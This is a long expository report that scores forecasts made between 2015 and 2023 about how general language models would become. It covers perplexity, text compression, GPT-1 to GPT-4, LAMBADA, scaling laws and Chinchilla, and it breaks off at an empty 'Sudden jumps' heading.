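# How forecasts about the generality of language modeling fared, 2015 to 2023

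## What was being forecast, and how can the forecasts be scored?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. In 2015 such systems produced imitation Shakespeare that looked like a play but made no sense. By March 2023 OpenAI's model GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers and solve two-thirds of a standard set of Python problems, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

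Between 2015 and 2023, researchers disagreed about where language modeling would lead. Some thought that bigger models and more text would be enough to produce a system that could do almost any language task. Several linguists and cognitive scientists held that a machine could not learn what text was about from text alone. In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to arrive as many specialized services.

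### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their standard textbook, give the example of an unfinished sentence, "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model assigns high probability to "blue" or "clear" as the next word and very little to "refrigerator". In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "preposterous" might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous" (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Vocabularies range from about 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token at each step.

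Take the sentence "The dog barked", ignore the full stop, and suppose (these numbers are invented) that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the opening word, "dog" 0.05 after "The", and "barked" 0.1 after "The dog". Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.001. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 1.61, 3.00 and 2.30, for an average of 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, which here comes to 10. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had been picking among ten equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give "dog" 0.1 and "barked" 0.4. Its average loss would be 1.61 and its perplexity 5. (Some papers take logarithms to base 2 and raise 2 to the power of the loss; the perplexity comes out the same.)

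Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

More context makes for better predictions. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On new text from the same newspaper, the perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two words. They caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better results on a task such as translation. Much of the argument between 2015 and 2023 was about whether better prediction would lead to new abilities.

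Skill at predicting the next token can differ widely from skill at other tasks. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller still beat every player. Part of the gap may come from the way tokens split words, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Still, people who are worse than the small model at guessing tokens can translate a letter or fix a program far better than it can. The open question for forecasters was what else machines that were good at guessing tokens would be able to do.

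### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. It uses a broad mass of text and produces a base model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples for each task, and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google took a similar approach in *BERT* (2018), but BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it is not strictly a next-token predictor.

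In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for every new task. Their alternative was to put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In the example that *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, a zero-shot prompt consists of the instruction "Translate English to French" and then "cheese =>", with the answer left blank. A few-shot prompt adds some finished pairs above the blank, such as "sea otter => loutre de mer".

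A forecast about zero-shot ability needs a test that gives the model no examples, because the number of examples affects the score. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

Post-training is the training done after pretraining to make a base model more useful: training on instructions, on human preferences, or on answers that a program can check. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Other trainers then ranked alternative replies, and their rankings supplied the reward for a further round of training. Later recipes have more steps. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists three for one small open model, ending with reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, but takes its own measurements on the base model, before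 those steps. A forecast about what predicting text can achieve by itself should also be tested on the base model, because a success by ChatGPT doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining or post-training.

All these forecasts were about generality, which here means the range of tasks a system can do without separate training for each, regardless of how well it does them. GPT-1 and BERT had broad pretraining but were not very general in use, because each task required its own fine-tuned copy. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, called the systems of its day "narrow experts". GPT-2, by contrast, could do rudimentary translation, summarization and question answering without separate training for any of them, though OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that its scores were far from the best available.

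### The systems

The earliest systems in the list below are recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and keep a running summary of it. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained several to predict the next character. Given the word "hello", a network is trained to predict "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" after "hel", and "o" after "hell". All the systems from GPT-1 onward use the Transformer, a network design that relates the tokens in a passage directly to one another.

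This report gives model sizes only where they have been published. The size of Google's PaLM comes from *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), and the date of ChatGPT's release comes from *Large Language Models* (Minaee, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI gave no size for ChatGPT, and it withheld GPT-4's, citing competition and safety.

| Date | System | Parameters | Training and use |
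|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Karpathy's recurrent networks | about 3.5 million in one example | Next character; imitates one body of text |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | about 100 million | Next token; fine-tuned for each task |
| October 2018 | BERT | 110 million and 340 million | Hidden words; fine-tuned for each task |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Next token; zero-shot prompts |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Next token; zero-shot and few-shot prompts |
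| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Next token; few-shot prompts |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | not published | Post-trained for conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | withheld | Accepts text and images; post-trained |

The parameter count grew about 150,000-fold from the 2015 network to PaLM, but size is only a rough guide to ability. Google's follow-up, PaLM 2, had fewer parameters than PaLM and was better at mathematics and programming, so a forecast could be right about how large models would get and still be wrong about what they could do.

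### Three kinds of claim

Some of the forecasts concern what is possible in principle. When the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, they gave no date or test score. One clear success refutes a claim that something is impossible and proves a claim that it is possible, but repeated failures can't settle either claim, because the next system might succeed.

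Predictions of what a system will score by a given date are much easier to check. They specify a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a number and a deadline, and the result can be looked up when the deadline arrives. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing power, lead to similar predictions, usually tied to an amount of computing instead of a date.

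Other claims are about how the technology will be organized. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, general capability comes from a growing collection of services and not from a single agent. This is hard to check because it is unclear what counts as one system. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT once and then fine-tuned separate copies for eleven tasks. An observer in 2018 could reasonably have called that one general system or eleven specialized ones.

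A single paper can make all three kinds of claim. Being right about a test score doesn't count as being right about the question of principle, so each claim has to be scored separately.

### Keeping score

The record for each forecast has five entries: the claim as its author made it, the date, any conditions attached, the check, and the outcome. The outcome is "held" if the check confirmed the forecast, "held in part" if it confirmed only a separable part, and "failed" if the conditions were met but the result went the other way. It is "not tested" if the conditions never arose, the deadline has not passed, or no available check tests what the author claimed.

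OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, is a convenient first example to score. OpenAI set the numbers before training finished, using only information available before it began. The forecasters extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. When they ran GPT-4 on the problems, the predictions were very accurate for the group OpenAI chose to plot and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. The forecast therefore held in part. OpenAI scored it itself and published the prediction and the result together.

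People who score forecasts carelessly most often go wrong by overlooking the conditions attached to them. For example, GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, but this does not settle whether forecasters were wrong to doubt that language models could do arithmetic without special training. OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in the pretraining data, and the prompts contained five worked examples.

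The choice of test can also determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose someone had predicted in 2020 that a language model would program "at human level" by 2023. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems, but its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the fifth percentile. Someone who had seen both results could pick the benchmark that gave the answer they wanted. A forecast should therefore be scored by the test it named or, if it named none, by reporting the results that support it alongside those that don't.

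### Hindsight, vague wording and misreading

Evidence up to 2026 can show whether a forecast held, but whether it was reasonable depends on what its author could have known at the time. In early 2020, the progress that followed was not obvious. GPT-2 had answered 4% of the questions in one factual test without fine-tuning, and it was more than 35 points behind the best system on a reading-comprehension test. Even Brown and colleagues, who were about to report a large improvement, wrote that the approach "clearly requires substantial improvement" before it could be of practical use. It was not foolish to expect little after seeing those results, though the expectation turned out to be wrong.

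Vague wording creates the opposite problem, because it makes forecasts hard to prove wrong. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it wrote that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". Performance did increase, but the forecast gave no number or date, and a gain of one point would have satisfied it as well as a gain of fifty. Such a forecast can be scored as correct, with a note that it was unlikely to fail. It can't be credited with predicting GPT-4's exam results, which it never mentioned.

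Claims also change as they pass from one writer to the next. For some time, people commonly put human perplexity at predicting text at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which would put humans well ahead. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure to a 2017 study that had never measured human prediction. Its researchers had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, fitted a curve to the scores of some weak models, and extended the curve far past the data. A 2020 presentation repeated the result as a fact about people. Anyone who used 12 as the threshold for "human level" would have judged that GPT-3 fell short, even though much smaller models beat people when the two were compared directly.

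Hindsight can make authors seem to have predicted more than they did. Karpathy's essay is mostly about imitation and how entertaining it is, but its title is now easy to read as a prophecy of general intelligence. Karpathy remarked that a network trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham was "not going to replace Paul Graham anytime soon". Skeptics can be misread in the same way. An argument that text alone cannot teach meaning is a prediction that a chatbot will fail the bar exam only if its author drew that conclusion. If only the author's followers or opponents drew it, the forecast should be attributed to them.

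## What did researchers expect from next-word prediction between 2015 and 2019?

Most researchers who trained language models between 2015 and 2018 expected them to be useful as parts of other systems, for example to improve a speech recognizer or give a classifier a better starting point. Few wrote that a single model might do many tasks by itself, although people interested in text compression had suggested something similar years earlier.

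### Compression as a test of intelligence

A program that predicts text well can also compress it. If the sender and the receiver run the same model, each character takes about −log₂ *p* bits to send, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a character takes one bit if *p* was 1/2 and four bits if it was 1/16. The average number of bits per character is the model's loss in base 2, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

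Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, connected text prediction with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as completing "Roses are". Claude Shannon and later researchers had asked people to guess the next character in a text, and estimated from the results that English narrative contains at most 1.3 bits of information per character. No compression program had reached that level.

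Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that an ideal text compressor would amount to a machine that passes the Turing test, though it might not be possible to build one. The essay made the case for the Hutter Prize, which at first rewarded programs for compressing the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. Better prediction should also help with narrower tasks. For example, a speech recognizer has to choose "recognize speech" over the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach", and a good model of text gives the first a much higher probability (Mahoney, *Large Text Compression Benchmark*). Bowery (2006), in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, quoted a more abstract argument of Mahoney's, based on Marcus Hutter's proof that finding the best behavior for a rational agent is equivalent to compressing what the agent observes.

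These claims are about an ideal compressor, which nobody has built, so they count as not tested. Two people also made numerical forecasts. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page about the dissertation, Mahoney wrote that the AI problem seemed "close to being solved" and that a solution would need roughly 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. In July 2007, Baldrson, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, reported in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that a Hutter Prize winner had reached 1.319 bits per character. Baldrson took 1.3, the top of Shannon's range, as the threshold for artificial intelligence.

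Both forecasts failed. In 2019 GPT-2 scored 0.93 bits per byte on the prize's original file, and 0.98 bits per character on a version of Wikipedia reduced to the 26 letters and the space, the alphabet of the human experiments. It had trained on 40 gigabytes of text, about four times Mahoney's upper figure. Yet OpenAI's researchers judged its performance on practical tasks "far from use-able". (GPT-2 could not have won the prize, which counts the size of the decompression program, because its parameters take up far more space than the file.)

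One likely reason is that the score is an average over all characters, most of which are easy to predict. A model can improve its score a great deal by learning spelling and grammar while still missing the few words that depend on understanding the passage. The compression argument correctly implied that better prediction would bring other abilities, but it didn't show which would come first or how anyone would get a translation out of a program built to predict text.

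### Better parts for other systems

In May 2015 Karpathy found that a network trained only to predict characters could learn things it had not been explicitly trained to learn. About 5% of the cells in the networks behaved in ways a person could interpret. One switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them, because keeping track of quotations makes the next character easier to predict. The networks failed to stay consistent over longer stretches of text. One trained on the Linux source code wrote plausible C that used variables it had never defined, and another began a mathematical proof and ended it as a lemma.

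Karpathy predicted that recurrent networks would become "a pervasive and critical component to intelligent systems". He was partly right, as they were the usual choice for language modeling for about three years before the Transformer replaced them. He also called attention, which lets a network look back at selected parts of its input, the most interesting recent innovation in network design. That passing remark held up better, since the Transformer is built around attention.

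That November, in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Google researchers Dai and Le (2015) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in unlabeled text, then used its parameters as the starting point for a classifier. When sorting IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, a network without this preparation got 13.5% wrong. With it, the error rate fell to 7.64% according to the paper's table, or 8.98% according to its text.

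Pretraining the network to read a passage and then reproduce it worked even better, giving a record-low error rate of 7.24%. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction might be "a short-term objective" that taught the network only about the next few words. On the shorter reviews of Rotten Tomatoes, next-word pretraining slightly raised the error rate, from 20.3% to 21.7%.

Dai and Le's main expectation in 2015, that unlabeled text could make up for scarce labeled examples, proved correct. Their tentative doubt about next-word prediction proved wrong three years later, when GPT-1 used the same objective and beat the best earlier results on most of its tasks. GPT-1's developers attributed the short range of the earlier systems to their recurrent networks, not to the objective.

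Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google Brain focused on prediction itself in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016). On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of sentences in random order, they cut the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters, and a combination of several models reached 23.7. They pursued this partly because a better language model often, though not always, improves the speech recognizer or translator that contains it. They wrote that a very good model of human language would "require large models, and thus large amounts of data". That forecast held, although they did not say how large.

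### A test that needed the whole passage

Because the One Billion Word Benchmark shuffles its sentences, a model can do well on it without following a story. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test of whether models can follow one. The test contains 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, and the model has to guess the last word of each. In one passage, a woman tells a man that he just has to click the shutter. He nods, throws his cigarette away and takes the camera, and "camera" is the word the model has to guess.

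The researchers first removed passages whose last word was even slightly likely according to four simple language models. Two people in a row then had to guess the word correctly from the rest of the passage. Finally, up to ten more people saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each, and the researchers kept the passage only if none of them guessed the word. They kept about one in 25 of the passages shown to people.

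The best language model tested on LAMBADA in 2016 predicted 0.1% of the passages' last words correctly. Picking a capitalized word at random from the passage got 7.3%, since the answer was often a character's name. The models were reasonably good at ordinary prediction. A recurrent network that got none of the LAMBADA words right predicted 21.9% of the last words in unfiltered passages from the same novels. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that the test was partly biased against such models, because they had removed passages whose last words similar models could easily predict.

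"The LAMBADA dataset: Word prediction requiring a broad discourse context" (2016) tested whether models could predict the last word of a passage when doing so required more than the final sentence. The researchers' "hunch" was that a successful model would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about what was stored in it. They also said they would be surprised if minor changes to the models they tested led to human-level results. In 2019 GPT-2 got 52.66% of the words right, and 63.24% when its developers excluded common words that rarely end a sentence. The hunch about memory was partly right, because GPT-2 did need earlier text and could use up to 1,024 tokens of it, but it had no separate memory store or added reasoning component. The doubt about minor changes held, since GPT-2 was a different kind of network and was trained on far more text.

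### One unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. They then used labeled reviews to train a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 internal values, and noticed that it relied almost entirely on one of them, which was high for favorable reviews and low for unfavorable ones. With a cutoff on that value alone, they classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. When they fixed the value at positive or negative and had the network generate text, it produced reviews with the matching sentiment.

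The classifier also needed very few labeled examples. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it matched some earlier systems with about a dozen and beat all of them with a few hundred. This was stronger evidence than Karpathy's quotation cell, because sentiment depends on what a review says and not just on its punctuation.

But the ability did not transfer well to other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, using ten thousand times as many labeled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did slightly better. The network did badly at judging how similar two image captions were in meaning. Radford and colleagues called it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on product reviews to represent precisely what a caption means. They recommended a larger model and a wider mix of text. GPT-2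 had both two years later, and the advice held up well. In 2017, though, they were forecasting better representations for classifiers to use, and did not predict that the model would do the tasks itself.

### 2018: from added features to fine-tuned copies

*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, the clearest example of a language model used as a component of other systems. ELMo consists of two recurrent networks, one reading forward and one backward, and represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. Engineers fed these numbers into their existing system for each task. This improved on the best earlier result in every task ELMo's developers tried, with up to 20% fewer errors, but each task still had its own system. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024) points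 out that ELMo's developers presented it as a way to represent words, not as a model to fine-tune.

ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, instead fine-tuned the language model itself. It improved on Dai and Le's method but still used a recurrent network and was still tested on text classification.

GPT-1 extended fine-tuning to other kinds of task. Radford and colleagues wanted a "universal representation" that would need little adaptation, and they achieved this by rewriting the input for every task as sequences of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two with a dollar sign. For a question with several possible answers, they made one sequence per answer and had the model score each. Fine-tuning added only a small output layer and embeddings for the markers.

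GPT-1 raised the best score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 35.0 to 45.4, and for choosing the right ending to a short story from 77.6% to 86.5%. It scored 56.0% on one small set of inference problems, below the 61.7% of a system trained on several tasks together. The GPT-1 paper also examined what the model could do before fine-tuning, but only as part of the analysis.

These researchers expected that predicting text would teach a network things useful for other tasks, and they were clearly right. None of them said that a single unmodified model could never do many tasks. They were not trying to build one, and it would be unfair to mark them wrong for failing to predict it.

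### Other routes to generality

Many researchers looked for generality in agents, which, unlike language models that only predict text, choose actions and learn from the results. In 2016 DeepMind released a set of game-like three-dimensional worlds called DeepMind Lab, and OpenAI released Gym, a collection of games and simulated tasks with a common interface. Researchers hoped that an agent that had to explore, remember and plan in many different worlds would learn skills that worked in all of them.

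This was more a research program than a forecast with a date. Read as a forecast of how systems would first learn a broad range of language tasks, it was wrong, because GPT-2 learned them from web pages, without any game or simulation. GPT-2 was not an agent, so its results did not test the larger claim that a system needs practice in acting to act well.

Another idea was to train one model on many language tasks at once. In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues wrote ten tasks as questions and answers and trained a single model on all of them. In February 2019 OpenAI's researchers cited *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, which Dani Yogatama and colleagues had published a month earlier, as reporting only modest improvements from multitask training. This is evidence of how limited such training was at the time, but not strong evidence about what a model might learn from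 a much larger body of ordinary text.

OpenAI's *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* raised a further objection. A system usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well, and when the goal is to generalize across tasks, each task with its data counts as only one example. The two most ambitious projects by then had used 10 and 17 tasks. People were unlikely to create thousands of datasets by hand, so the tasks would have to come from somewhere else.

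### GPT-2 and the tasks already in the text

The GPT-2 paper's answer was that the tasks were already on the web. A system built for one task has to estimate the probability of an output given an input. A general system also has to know which task it is doing, so it has to estimate

p(output | input, task).

A task's instruction, input and output can all be written as text. A translation exercise, for example, can be written as the instruction "translate to french", then an English sentence, then the French one. A language model can process this like any other passage, predicting the French sentence from the text before it. A model that predicted every token of such passages as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible, so in principle it would need no separate training in translation.

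It was unclear whether this would work in practice. In early experiments, large models learned tasks written out this way, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervised training. Web pages rarely present tasks so neatly, though the researchers found some natural demonstrations, such as a man complaining about the word "perfume" and saying the French "parfum" was better. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognize and perform such tasks because doing so would improve its predictions.

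To collect as many demonstrations as possible, OpenAI gathered pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. This produced about 8 million documents. The researchers removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and tried to remove pages that were not in English.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on four tasks without fine-tuning. The translation and summarization scores measure how much the output overlaps with versions written by people, and the reading comprehension score measures overlap with the correct answer.

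| Task | GPT-2 | A simple comparison | A stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 55 | Equal to or better than 3 of 4 trained baselines | People: 89 |
| English to French | 5 | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher | – |
| French to English | 11.5 | Better than several systems trained without paired translations | Best such system: 33.5 |
| Summarization | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 | Best system: 32.8 |
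| Factual questions | 4.1% | Most common answer for each question type: 1.0% | Systems that search documents: 30–50% |

Reading comprehension was the best of these results, because GPT-2 had not trained on the more than 127,000 questions and answers used to train the baselines. But GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

GPT-2's summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random from the article, and they got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The researchers had prompted GPT-2 by adding "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after the article, which is how people on the internet introduce a short version. But the score fell by 6.4 points without that prompt, so GPT-2 had evidently learned that a summary usually follows it.

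GPT-2's performance on French translation was a surprise, since filtering had left only about 10 megabytes of French in its training text, roughly a five-hundredth of what similar translation projects used. On factual questions, GPT-2 was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of answers it was most confident about. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, tried 100 of the questions and claimed 17 correct answers, though according to a footnote he got 14.

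The paper calls all these results zero-shot, but the prompts for translation and factual questions included worked examples, so those two tests were few-shot under the usual definition. They still involved no change to the model, which was the point in dispute.

OpenAI's researchers correctly speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform tasks it found in text. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model in the same experiment, and its response to "TL;DR:" is hard to explain otherwise. The forecast was modest, since a model can begin to do a task and still do it badly, and the researchers did not say how much larger a model would have to be before the results were useful. They planned to return to fine-tuning next, and were unsure whether GPT-2's size would make up for reading text in only one direction, which BERT's results had suggested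 was a handicap. A year later, with GPT-3, OpenAI made prompting the main method instead.

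## Which predictions about scaling came true?

OpenAI made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 because its researchers expected size to bring new abilities. People who argued about that expectation often merged three claims. The first is that loss falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The second is that a model with a lower loss can do tasks that a model with a higher loss can't. The third and boldest is that scale alone, with no further fundamental ideas, leads to general intelligence.

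The prediction that loss would keep falling with scale came true. Models also gained new abilities, as predicted, but hardly anyone said in advance which ones or when. The boldest prediction, about what scale alone could achieve, is mostly untested because developers changed much more than scale.

### Power laws for loss

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how quickly error falls as the training set grows. The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, took leading systems for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each on a small slice of its dataset, roughly doubled the slice, and repeated, looking for the best model size each time. In all four fields, error followed a power law once the slice was large enough:

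error ∝ (amount of data)^−β.

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the loss by the same percentage, which depends on the exponent β. Theory had mostly suggested a β of 0.5 or 1, but for models that predict words it was about 0.066. Ten times the data would therefore cut the loss by 14%, compared with 68% if β were 0.5.

Different network designs moved the error curve up or down but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues expected larger datasets and models to keep improving accuracy predictably until only irreducible error remained, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable.

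Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for Transformers, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. They fitted one formula each for parameters (N), tokens of data (D) and compute (C):

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, and N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance. The compute formula also assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. The network's shape mattered very little by comparison. A model could be much wider and shallower than another of the same size and reach nearly the same loss.

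With a compute exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67, and its perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by 21%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

GPT-3 was an early check outside the range of the original experiments. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, while the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions gives 1.73. The two curves come from different collections of text, so some of the agreement may be luck, but the trend showed no sign of breaking down. The exponent has also held up. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that nearly all studies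 that fit a simple power law find a compute exponent of about 0.05.

### How Chinchilla changed the advice

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to use more compute, but their advice proved wrong. They recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data."

Kaplan and colleagues thought a larger model could make do with relatively little text, even though the exponent for data is higher than the one for parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this view to sample efficiency, meaning that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

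Developers largely followed the advice. The big models of 2020 and 2021 varied widely in size, but most were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Then, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens. With all three, they found that the two should increase in roughly equal proportion, each growing about 3.2-fold for ten times the compute.

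"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and the loss improves as the steps get smaller. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. A loss measured partway through a long run is worse than the final loss of a shorter run planned to end at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data appeared to grow slowly with scale. Most of the earlier models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

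Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
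| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tasks. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the new advice helped a model on the scale of GPT-2 as much as using 1.75 times the compute, and a model on the scale of PaLM as much as using four times the compute.

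The correction also affected a conjecture by Kaplan and colleagues that Transformers might reach their best possible performance at around a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though they said these numbers could easily be off by a factor of ten. They chose that point because their formulas contradict each other beyond it. Under their advice, data grows so slowly with compute (C) that the loss it allows falls only as about C^−0.03, while the compute formula predicts a fall of C^−0.05. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the loss it allows falls as about C^−0.048, which nearly matches the compute formula and moves the contradiction much further away. The conjecture is best scored as untested, because developers stopped dividing their compute in the way it assumed.

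### GPT-4's loss

The most impressive forecast of loss came from OpenAI, which fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from the run, the company predicted its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

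The forecast of GPT-4's loss held. It was a demanding forecast because an error in the slope that is invisible among small models becomes large when extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute. But as with the HumanEval forecast, OpenAI published the prediction and the result together, and the test covered only code. The formula also didn't predict exam results, so knowing GPT-4's loss to three decimal places wouldn't have shown whether it could pass the bar exam.

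### What GPT-3 gained from size

Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt would improve with scale, as loss had. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

Across 42 benchmarks, average zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and average few-shot scores rose faster. On the reading-comprehension test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and about 80% of the three-digit ones, while the next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems.

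The hypothesis held on the whole, though GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another.

It was less clear what the scores measured. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argued that a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can work out from the prompt what the task is. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score can overstate their improvement at the task itself. On most of the tasks that OpenAI compared, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT model 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist took this as a sign that small models already had much of the ability.

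Another writer on language models, janus, had found evidence for this in translation. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. Examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear. In a comment on nost's essay, janus reported a similar effect when asking GPT-3 to sort five numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the request looked like Python code documentation.

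These results are a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 learned new skills from its prompts. They are a weaker objection to the forecast about generality, because a system that can infer a task from its prompt and do it is useful for more tasks than one that needs fine-tuning first, even if both contain the same knowledge.

### Sudden jumps

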